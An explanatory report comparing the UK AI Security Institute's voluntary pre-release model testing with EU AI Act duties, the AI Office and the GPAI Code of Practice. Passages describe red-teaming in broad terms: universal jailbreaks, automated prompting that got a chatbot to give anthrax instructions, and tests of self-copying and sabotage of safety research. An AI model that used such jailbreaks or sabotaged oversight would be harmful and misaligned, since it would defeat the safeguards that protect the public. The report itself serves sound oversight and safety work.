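# UK voluntary pre-deployment testing and the EU general-purpose AI code: what a comparison can show

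## Two ways for governments to check advanced AI models

The United Kingdom and the European Union each have a public body that examines the most advanced AI models, the large trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models for dangerous abilities, often before release and only with the developer's agreement. The EU's AI Office, a department of the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises developers under the AI Act and has had the power to enforce it with fines since August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build many of the most capable models, deal with both bodies.

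### The AI Security Institute

The British government founded AISI in November 2023, the month it hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gives the government's reasons. Companies were already testing their own models, but with "no common standard in quality or consistency", and nobody outside the companies could verify the results. Some tests also require knowledge that only a state holds. For instance, testers may need secret government information about weapons to find out whether a model could help someone build one. Ministers also had not decided how to regulate advanced AI, and wanted the government to understand the technology first.

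The paper gave the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The institute was to do this by evaluating models, doing safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. The evaluations would look at how much a model could help malicious users, for example with hacking or with chemical and biological weapons, and at the model's effects on society. They would also examine whether a developer's safeguards (the measures meant to stop people using a model for harm) hold up under attack, and whether people might lose the ability to constrain an AI system.

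AISI is not a regulator, and ministers said from the start that it would not determine government regulation. It would not be responsible for decisions to release a model, and its tests would not aim to designate any system as "safe". The department also acknowledged that tests might not reveal the full extent of a model's abilities. Any influence AISI has comes from what it finds and whom it tells. A developer can release a model despite a worrying result from AISI, but cannot claim that AISI approved the model if it later causes harm.

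In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). The trade association ADS explained in *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025) that the new name would reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications. In July 2026 the government broke up the science and technology department, and the Cabinet Office announced in *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) that responsibility for AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. AISI's official page now gives its mission as equipping governments "with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI".

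None of these changes gave AISI any legal power over developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it cannot compel a company to share a model and depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests. Outside pressure can also disrupt this cooperation, as it did in autumn 2026, when a White House request to American developers interrupted AISI's early access for 17 days. A legal right of access would require new legislation. At the end of November 2026, the British government was still relying on requests. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation of their models.

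### The AI Act and the AI Office

The AI Act is a 2024 EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. Much of it covers particular uses of AI and has little bearing on this comparison. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, and a longer set of high-risk uses, such as software that scores exams or sorts job applications. A separate chapter covers the models themselves, however they are used.

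That chapter covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The legal definition, which appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, describes a GPAI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products and services. It excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for these models, the duties also apply to companies outside the EU that place a model on the EU market, including through the cloud or as a download. An American developer with European customers therefore falls under the Act.

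Some GPAI models carry extra duties because they may pose systemic risk, which the European Commission describes as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the Act presumes a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetical steps of a computer. The Commission can also designate a model itself. A developer may contest the presumption by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk. The threshold is useful because anyone who knows how much computing went into a model can apply it without first testing the model. But it is only a rough measure of risk, since a model trained with less computing may be more dangerous than one trained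 with more.

Every GPAI developer must document certain information about its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used in training, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Under the wording in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, developers of systemic-risk models must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The risks that concern the Commission include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Most of these also appeared in AISI's founding paper. The British and European authorities have similar concerns and differ mainly in their powers to address them.

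The AI Office, which the Commission established in January 2024, enforces these duties. When its powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that they included evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Of these powers, AISI has only the first, and it needs developers' agreement to use it.

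### The Code is optional and the Act is not

The General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice (the Code) turns the general wording of the Act into more practical guidance for developers. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with input from more than 1,000 participants, according to Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, and it came out on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all GPAI developers, while its third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to the few that make systemic-risk models.

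The UK's pre-deployment testing and the EU's code for general-purpose AI are both voluntary, though people who compare them often describe the EU code as binding. The European Commission calls the Code "a voluntary tool" in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Any developer may decline to sign, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. The EU AI Act is binding on signatories and non-signatories, and the Code is one way for a developer to show that it meets the Act's requirements.

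Suppose two companies release systemic-risk models in Europe, but only one has signed the EU Code. Both must assess and mitigate their models' risks and report serious incidents. The signatory can use the Code to show compliance, and the AI Office will focus on whether it follows the Code. The other company must show compliance by other adequate means. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing the Code suggests that such a company compare its own measures with those in the Code, and warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. A company that has not signed may therefore still measure itself against the Code, which gives the Code some influence beyond its signatories but does not make it law.

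A company can also sign part of the code. xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter. It still has transparency and copyright duties, and has to show by other means that it fulfils them.

The Code, in the version at artificialintelligenceact.eu, states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so a signatory could follow the Code and still be found to have breached the law. The Code may also be temporary, since Article 55 lets developers of systemic-risk models rely on codes of practice only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a formal technical specification for meeting the law.

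AISI's agreements with developers resemble the Code in that a company can refuse either. But a company that refuses an agreement with AISI has no further obligation to it, whereas a company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the AI Act. AISI's testing should therefore be compared with the Act, the AI Office and the Code taken together.

### How the two arrangements developed

AISI began pre-release testing of AI models in 2024, more than a year before the EU's duties for general-purpose AI models applied.

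| Date | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | The government hosts the Bletchley Park summit and founds AISI | |
| January 2024 | | The Commission establishes the AI Office |
| During 2024 | AISI carries out its first pre-deployment tests | The AI Act becomes law |
| February 2025 | AISI takes its present name | |
| 10 July 2025 | | The Code comes out |
| 2 August 2025 | | The Act's duties for GPAI developers begin to apply |
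| July 2026 | AISI moves to the Cabinet Office | |
| 2 August 2026 | | The AI Office gains its enforcement powers |

From August 2025 to August 2026, the duties were law but the AI Office could not yet enforce them. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission also told early signatories that it would treat them as acting in good faith if they had not carried out every commitment immediately after signing. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the Office's first formal demands to 24 August 2026, the same month its enforcement powers began. European enforcement was only four months old in early December 2026, so the record for judging its results is very short.

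### Why people compare them

AISI relies on developers' consent and its own technical skill. Its staff test the models directly, and developers have a reason to give them access if they find problems that the developers' own staff missed. But developers can withdraw their consent. The AI Office relies on law and mostly on documents. Developers must write down how they manage risk, and officials can demand more when the answers are inadequate. However, these documents may describe a model's risks less accurately than a good test would.

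In *Looking Ahead*, a policy brief published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in March 2025, Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues made an early comparison of the mandates of the UK's AISI and the EU's AI Office. They found that both bodies were to develop evaluations and watch for unforeseen risks from general-purpose AI, but only the AI Office was also to support the application of rules and investigate possible infringements. By then, AISI had evaluated 16 models and run joint pre-deployment tests with its American counterpart. The AI Office had organised the drafting of the Code, but it had carried out no technical evaluations and was still looking for a lead scientific adviser.

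The gap in testing capacity has probably narrowed since, but it has not closed. The Commission has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, and a panel of 60 independent experts now supports enforcement. The AI Security Institute says on its website that it has more than 100 technical staff. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The figures are not exactly comparable, since the first covers a whole institute's technical staff and the second a single unit, but they suggest that the AI Security Institute has more capacity for hands-on testing.

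Unlike most later comparisons, the Oxford brief examined where the two bodies should work together and where they should stay separate, without trying to judge which was more effective. That judgment would hardly have been possible in March 2025, when the Code was unfinished and the EU duties were not yet in force. The brief suggested that AISI's evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks could help developers demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. If a developer uses the evaluations this way, both arrangements may have contributed to an improvement in its safeguards.

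A useful comparison has to start with which models each arrangement covers, because neither a test nor a legal duty can improve a model outside its scope. It then has to establish what each arrangement produced, such as a weakness that a developer fixed, a document that outsiders can read or a formal demand from a regulator. The hardest task is to determine how much of any change in developers' conduct is due to AISI or to EU law, because the same few companies were dealing with both.

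## How the UK institute gets access to a model and tests it

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes one AISI test in detail. In May 2025 AISI began attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse. It continued through the release in July of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and the release of GPT-5 in August. The account comes from the company under test and covers safeguards more than the underlying model's abilities. But Anthropic described a similar arrangement on the day OpenAI published its account, and AISI's own publications fill some of the gaps.

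### The agreement

The public part of an agreement with AISI is usually a memorandum of understanding, a short statement of what two parties intend to do. In 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then responsible for AISI, published memoranda with Anthropic in February, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. All three are voluntary and not legally binding. They cover much more than testing, including the use of AI in public services and, in OpenAI's case, building data infrastructure in Britain.

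The memoranda cover AISI only briefly. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), Anthropic and AISI "will continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is worded more loosely, stating that the existing partnership with AISI "may" grow to include a new programme for sharing technical information. Google DeepMind made the strongest commitment. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company agreed to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" and to share information about signs that AI progress is speeding up. That memorandum runs for 36 months and does not define "priority".

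None of the three texts states which models AISI will receive, how long before release, or who decides what can be published afterwards. Those terms may be in other documents. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) refers to the company's "respective agreements" with AISI and with CAISI, the American government's testing body. DSIT (2026) stated in its annual report that AISI had "secured access agreements with the major frontier developers". The government does not appear to have published these agreements, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are binding, whether they set a minimum period for testing, or whether they let a developer veto publication.

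Testing began before the memoranda. *Safety first?* (2024), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group that studies data and AI, reports that before the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised AISI early access to their most advanced models. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) dates Google DeepMind's testing with AISI to November 2023, two years before the company's memorandum. It describes the memorandum as extending the work from testing to joint research, for which the company would share proprietary models and data.

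Microsoft announced an agreement with AISI in May 2026. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* covers this agreement and a parallel American one, and the company wrote that the two would include work to test its frontier models. It describes the British part mostly as research on methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities, the effectiveness of safeguards, and how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* gives the same scope. Neither announcement contains a promise of access before release, so the partnership may not work like OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

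### What the developer provides

Ordinary customers use a model through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send the model text and receive its replies. If the model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, a tester with only this access cannot tell whether it is capable of explaining it.

OpenAI gave AISI several things that customers do not get. These included "helpful-only" models, which have certain guardrails removed and so answer requests that the public version would refuse. OpenAI shared prototypes of safeguards it had not yet released. It also gave the testers its internal guidance defining biological misuse, so they knew what the safeguards were supposed to block.

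OpenAI uses separate AI models to monitor conversations for signs of misuse. AISI could read these monitors' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before reaching a verdict. This helped the testers find weaknesses more efficiently, because they could see how a monitor judged an attack as well as whether it flagged it. OpenAI also switched off particular protections on request so AISI could examine one component at a time, and it disabled the system that would normally ban the testers' accounts.

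Under a similar arrangement, Anthropic supplied models at every level of protection, from unprotected to fully safeguarded. Testers could develop an attack against an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. They also saw live scores from the company's classifiers, the programs that detect harmful conversations, so they could see how a change of wording affected the score. The company shared documents on the design of its safeguards and on known weaknesses.

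The AI Security Institute confirmed in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that both companies had provided "non-public tooling and safeguard details", but it left the specifics to the companies' own posts.

### The time available and the choice of tests

AISI worked with OpenAI for about three months up to the release of GPT-5, and the two met roughly once a week. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack again. OpenAI built special configurations for later rounds based on the findings from earlier ones. Anthropic and its government testers were in daily contact during the most important phases.

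These long collaborations on safeguards are a poor guide to how much time AISI gets with a finished model before launch. No published agreement sets a number of days. In April 2026 AISI released findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. A minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI had access to Mythos before release, but he did not say how long before, as recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

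The tests run by the AI Security Institute (AISI) broadly measure either what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. The institute's blog shows that the range of tests has grown. In May 2024 it reported tests of cyber, chemical and biological abilities, of the ability to act as an agent (to carry out a long task without supervision), and of safeguards. AISI has since added tests of whether a model could copy itself to other machines, whether it can change people's opinions, and whether it would sabotage research on AI safety.

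One of the cyber tests is a simulated attack on a company's network. The model has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. This gives more information than a set of exam questions because the model has to work out how to get from each step to the next and recover from mistakes. The result also depends on how much computing power the testers let the model use. AISI found that raising the usual limits changes both the measured ability and the apparent speed of progress, so a test with a low limit can make a model look less dangerous than it is.

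For the same reason, AISI sometimes removes protections. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that in cyber tests in July 2026, AISI gave models internet access and disabled the developers' cyber classifiers. Such a test estimates the most a model could do, but it is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could get from the commercial product with its safeguards in place.

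Safeguards are tested by a red team, a group that acts as an attacker. In the OpenAI test, the red team looked for universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model break its developer's rules, and a universal one works on many different harmful requests. The Star describes four AISI staff members trying to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. They first asked in several ways, and the chatbot refused. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied.

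### The private report and the public one

AISI tells the developer what it has found while a test is still under way. During the 2025 work it sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI assessed each one and decided how to respond, which could mean changing the product, changing how it enforced its rules, or training a classifier further. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, described the exchange to the New York Times: "They try to fix it, report something back to us."

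Much less reaches the public. AISI keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. Some of this secrecy is clearly for safety, since a working jailbreak for biological weapons advice would help people who want to cause harm. But it also makes the testing hard for outsiders to judge. In its report for the year to March 2026, DSIT put the number of advanced models tested at more than 30. By late October 2026, AISI's blog listed only six evaluations that each dealt with a single named model, though other posts compared several models or drew on results from many.

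AISI has also changed how it publishes its evaluations. In November and December 2024, AISI and its American counterpart published evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both with "pre-deployment" in the title. No later title on the blog contains that word, although a November 2025 post covered a pre-release "snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5, a copy of the model from one point in its development. For many models, readers now have to work out from dates and the developer's documents whether AISI tested before or after launch. It is also not public who makes the final decision to publish, or whether the developer sees the text first.

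### What AISI cannot do

OpenAI could have refused to cooperate at any stage of the 2025 test. It could have offered only the ordinary API, withdrawn the helpful-only models after the first embarrassing result, or released GPT-5 with every reported weakness unfixed. AISI had no legal power to require access, delay the release or order a repair. In September 2026, Anthropic kept a new model out of AISI's pre-release testing, according to eWEEK's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

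If AISI finds a serious flaw a week before a launch, it can tell the developer, warn ministers and the security agencies, and publish what it knows, but it cannot refer the case to a British regulator set up to deal with it. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that AISI had world-class technical capacity but remained "disconnected from regulatory action", according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The group wants a dedicated regulator with powers to compel access.

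### The criticism of shallow access

The Ada Lovelace Institute had made a more technical complaint two years earlier, in May 2024. After talking to dozens of people who worked on AI evaluation or on safety in other industries, it reported that access "usually consists of prompting the model" through an API. Testers could not examine the training data. The group argued that without knowing what a model has learned from, it is very hard to judge whether the model has dangerous abilities that nobody has thought to test, or whether the developer could have removed dangerous material before training.

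The group also warned of a "bait-and-switch". Small changes to a model can alter its behaviour unpredictably and may undo its safety features. If AISI tests one version and the developer then releases another, the results may have little bearing on the version the public uses. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because developers keep adjusting a model and its safeguards before and after launch. Even a perfect test of a model can't establish how safe a product built on it will be, because that depends on who uses the product and for what.

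The access that OpenAI and Anthropic described in September 2025 went far beyond prompting. AISI's work with OpenAI ran in repeated rounds and continued through two launches, so AISI was less likely to be testing an outdated version. AISI also tested the whole product, from single replies to the full user experience, and some of the flaws it found lay in how OpenAI had configured the product. A test of the model alone would probably have missed those flaws.

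But both accounts are mainly about safeguards against misuse, and both come from companies with a reason to describe their cooperation favourably. They do not show that every model gets the same treatment, or that Google DeepMind gives equal access. The complaint about training still stands. The Star reported in May 2026 that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained.

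Deep access makes the results harder to interpret. AISI had tools and information that a criminal would not have, and it did not face account bans. OpenAI pointed out that some of the failures AISI found would be much harder for a malicious user to reach, which is true but also convenient for the company. Flaws found with deep access may therefore make the immediate danger to the public look greater than it is, but finding no flaws with deep access is more reassuring than finding none with only an API.

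### Staff and money

AISI's technical staff grew to more than 100 in the year to March 2026, according to DSIT. The New York Times put the government's backing at £360 million, which appears to be a total over several years rather than an annual budget. CAISI was due to receive about $10 million for 2026. In October 2026 the British government increased AISI's funding as part of a package announced in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The increase was £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

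AISI's salaries are a weak point. Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies to work there. AISI depends on people who are willing to accept lower pay, at least for a few years.

### Why developers agree

Developers get the help of these specialists without hiring them. Google DeepMind's memorandum creates no financial commitment on either side. Microsoft described the expertise needed to test for national security risks as "uniquely held" by bodies such as AISI and CAISI and the agencies they work with. Companies can be expected to flatter a government partner, so their conduct is better evidence of their motives. OpenAI had engineers work on special versions of its systems for AISI and changed its products in response to the findings. A company that wanted only publicity could have offered much less. Access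 to expertise is the best-supported of the likely motives, although AISI is not the only source of it. OpenAI's biological safeguards also went through more than 5,000 hours of testing in other campaigns.

Reputation is another likely motive. OpenAI wrote that outside analysis "builds accountability and trust in our systems", and Microsoft gave trust as a reason for its agreements. Both companies, like Anthropic, publicised their cooperation, which shows that they think the association is worth advertising, but not whether it wins them customers.

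The evidence on relations with government is more circumstantial. The memoranda cover both cooperation with AISI and commercial opportunities, such as a possible "Gemini for Government" service from Google. DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, and Anthropic described the project as building on its memorandum. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* suggested that officials who come to depend on OpenAI's tools may favour the company in policy decisions, but this is a journalist's inference. All three memoranda state that they do not affect future procurement, and nothing public shows that a company won a contract because it had given AISI a model. Goodwill towards a company is harder to rule out because it need not appear in any contract.

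Developers may also cooperate to avoid a law that would force them to. British governments have kept that possibility open. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted in 2024 that the government of the day had accepted that legislation would ultimately be necessary. In July 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, while pointing out that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI already gave AISI their recent core models before release. A developer could reasonably conclude that continued cooperation makes a law less likely. However, there is almost no direct evidence for this motive. None of the companies gives it as a reason in its public accounts of the work, though they would gain little by doing so.

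A White House request interrupted AISI's early access for 17 days in autumn 2026. During that time, AISI still had its expertise, and the British government was still a possible customer and legislator. This suggests that a request from the developers' own government can outweigh these motives for giving AISI access.

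## How EU law turns into duties, reports and penalties

A developer that stops cooperating with AISI breaks no law. In the EU, a developer's legal duties begin while its model is still in training, and the AI Office should have several documents about the model by the time it is released. The AI Act describes the contents of those documents only briefly. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the Act's four short duties for systemic-risk models into ten detailed commitments.

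Suppose an American company has signed the whole Code and plans to release a new model in Europe on Monday 1 March 2027.

### The notice to the Commission

The Act presumes systemic risk once a model's training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, so the company has to keep count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that, in general, the count includes all computing that adds to the model's capabilities, even computing used to generate training data that the company then discards. In an example from the European Commission (2025), a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computing for all 100. It need not count the computing it uses to test the model.

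The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that it will. If the company realises on 4 January that the last stage of training will take the model past 10²⁵ operations, the notice is due by 18 January. The notice can include arguments that the model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects them, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. If the company sends no notice, the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk once it finds out about it.

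The company also has the ordinary duties of any GPAI developer. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires it to keep technical documentation on the model's training and testing, which the AI Office can ask to see, and to give separate information to businesses that build products on the model. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from these two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. Because the company is American, it must also appoint a representative in the EU before the release.

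### The Safety and Security Framework

The Framework describes how the company manages systemic risk across its models. For each main risk, the company must define measurable tiers of model capability and state which safeguards each tier would require. At least one tier must be beyond what the current model has reached. A tier for cyber offence might be the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, and explain whether outsiders, including governments, influence its release decisions.

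The company must approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. In this example, both deadlines fall on 15 February. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy, so the copy is due by 22 February at the latest, a week before the launch. The company must then review the Framework at least once a year.

The Framework must also state who in the company is responsible for systemic risk. One arrangement the Code accepts is to put risk monitoring under an executive who does not also run research or product development. Companies may still be unsure what this part of the Code requires. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published more than a year after the Code, focuses on the allocation of responsibilities because "the need for clarification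 is greatest here".

### The risk assessment

Every signatory must assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, the company describes how the harm could come about, gathers evidence, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a range of probabilities or a label such as "moderate".

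Testers have to draw out the model's full abilities, with at least as much skill as the people who might misuse it. Where appropriate, they should get the version with the fewest safeguards, like the helpful-only models that OpenAI gave AISI. Samwald and colleagues also give a minimum testing time of 20 business days for most risks and methods. None of the published agreements with AISI contains a minimum testing time.

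The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail. If the risks are not acceptable, it must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This is probably the most demanding promise in the Code. But the company both writes the criteria for acceptable risk and judges whether its model meets them. The AI Office can challenge that judgment, but the company does not have to wait for it to do so before releasing the model.

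### When outsiders must test the model

Article 55 of the Act requires adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model fail, but does not require outside testers. Under the Code, a signatory must have qualified, independent outside evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests.

An evaluator counts as independent if it does not depend on the company financially or operationally, has no management ties to it, and is free to reach its own conclusions. It also needs expertise in the risk concerned, good information security, and an agreement to protect any commercial secrets it sees. The company must give it adequate access and time, and may not store or analyse the evaluator's prompts or the model's replies without permission. The definition does not exclude government bodies, so AISI could serve as the outside evaluator, and a single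 test could count as both voluntary cooperation with the UK and evidence of compliance in the EU.

A company may go without outside evaluation if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. It has to start looking early, for instance with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If it finds nobody suitable, it must treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

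The company may also go without if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. The new model must not create a materially different way for the harm to happen, and it must score no higher than the older model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that add no material risk. The company must also know of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially raise the risk. The older model must either have gone through the full process or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. Either way, the company must know the older model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

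The comparison with older models has a weakness, since a model from before July 2025 may never have had an outside evaluation itself. This probably matters little for the most advanced models, because a new flagship normally outscores its predecessors and so would rarely qualify for the exception. The exception is more useful for smaller or cheaper models.

The exception for a failed search is more worrying. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the pool of evaluators qualified to assess the most advanced models as very thin. The European Commission has promised to take into account that the field is still developing and that evaluators' methods may be inconsistent at first. A company that uses either exception must justify doing so to the AI Office, but how much this requirement restrains companies will depend largely on how closely officials examine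 the justifications.

### What the AI Office has on release day

The Model Report contains the evidence about this particular model. The company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. It must also describe its safeguards and their limitations. The report must include all test results that bear on systemic risk, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can see some of what the model did instead of relying on scores and favourable examples. It must also include any available reports from outside evaluators.

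The AI Office must have access to the Model Report by the time the company releases the model, in this case 1 March. The company can send it that day, which leaves officials no time to read it before the public gets the model. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, by 22 March. In that case, it must send an interim report without delay, covering its reasons for going ahead and any important changes to the wider risk landscape. It can leave the detailed test results for the full report.

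So only the notice and the Framework must reach the AI Office before release day, and neither has to contain test results for the new model. The release does not need the AI Office's approval. The Office may know more if it has talked informally with the company during training, which the Commission encourages.

Companies submit their documents through a secure system called EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A signatory publishes only summaries of its Framework and Model Reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may remove commercial secrets and anything whose disclosure would weaken its safeguards. Most of the evidence from the EU process is therefore as hard for outsiders to examine as AISI's private reports.

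### Monitoring and incident reports

The company must keep monitoring the model after release, for example through user feedback, records of how people use it, and rewards for people who report flaws. Unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer, the company must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. Outsiders know less about AISI's right to publish.

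If the company learns something that seriously undermines its reasons for releasing the model, it must update the Model Report. If it plans a change to the model that would seriously undermine those reasons, it must repeat the full assessment before the changed version reaches users. This partly addresses the Ada Lovelace Institute's worry about developers testing one version and releasing another. The company must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when it will release a more capable model within a month.

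The Code turns the Act's duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines, which normally run from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
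| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must report an incident even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was the cause. It then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing. One weakness is that a company with poor monitoring may learn of an incident late and still meet the deadline, although it may have broken its promise to monitor.

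Much of this process depends on when a model is released, so people could disagree about how it applies to models that a company uses but never puts on the market.

### The process does not include routine government testing

The company never has to hand its model to a government laboratory in this process. The first draft of the Code came closer to requiring this. According to The Decoder, it called for independent testing before release and named the AI Office as one possible tester. The final Code keeps the outside testing but no longer names the AI Office as a tester.

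Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can still test a model itself, either to investigate systemic risks at EU level or to check whether a developer is complying when the information the Office has requested is insufficient. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then demand access to the model, including its source code, and bring in independent experts to test it.

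The AI Office has broad power to investigate systemic risk, and with enough staff it could perhaps use that power often. But the law does not require the office to test any model, before or after release. AISI, by contrast, tests models regularly but cannot insist on access.

The AI Office therefore has to learn about most problems in other ways. It can use the developers' own documents, reports from whistleblowers, and complaints from businesses that build on the models. The scientific panel of independent experts can also send it a formal alert about a systemic risk.

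### The powers in force since August 2026

The European Commission's simplest power is to request information. Under Article 91, it can demand the documents that the Act requires, or any further information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The threat of a fine should make developers more careful about what they write, but only if officials can tell when an answer is wrong.

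Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask a developer to add safeguards, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that does not comply risks a fine.

Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the duties of all GPAI developers, but oddly does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties for systemic-risk models. On a plain reading, the Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk only after its own evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern. The power to restrict or withdraw a model carries no such condition, and the Commission can still fine a developer for breaching Article 55.

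A case can also end by agreement. If a developer in talks with the AI Office offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation without a finding that they broke the rules.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets out the fines. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, fails to answer a request properly, refuses access for an evaluation, or ignores a corrective measure. The maximum is the same in every case, the larger of €15 million and 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year:

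maximum fine = max(€15 million, 0.03 × annual turnover)

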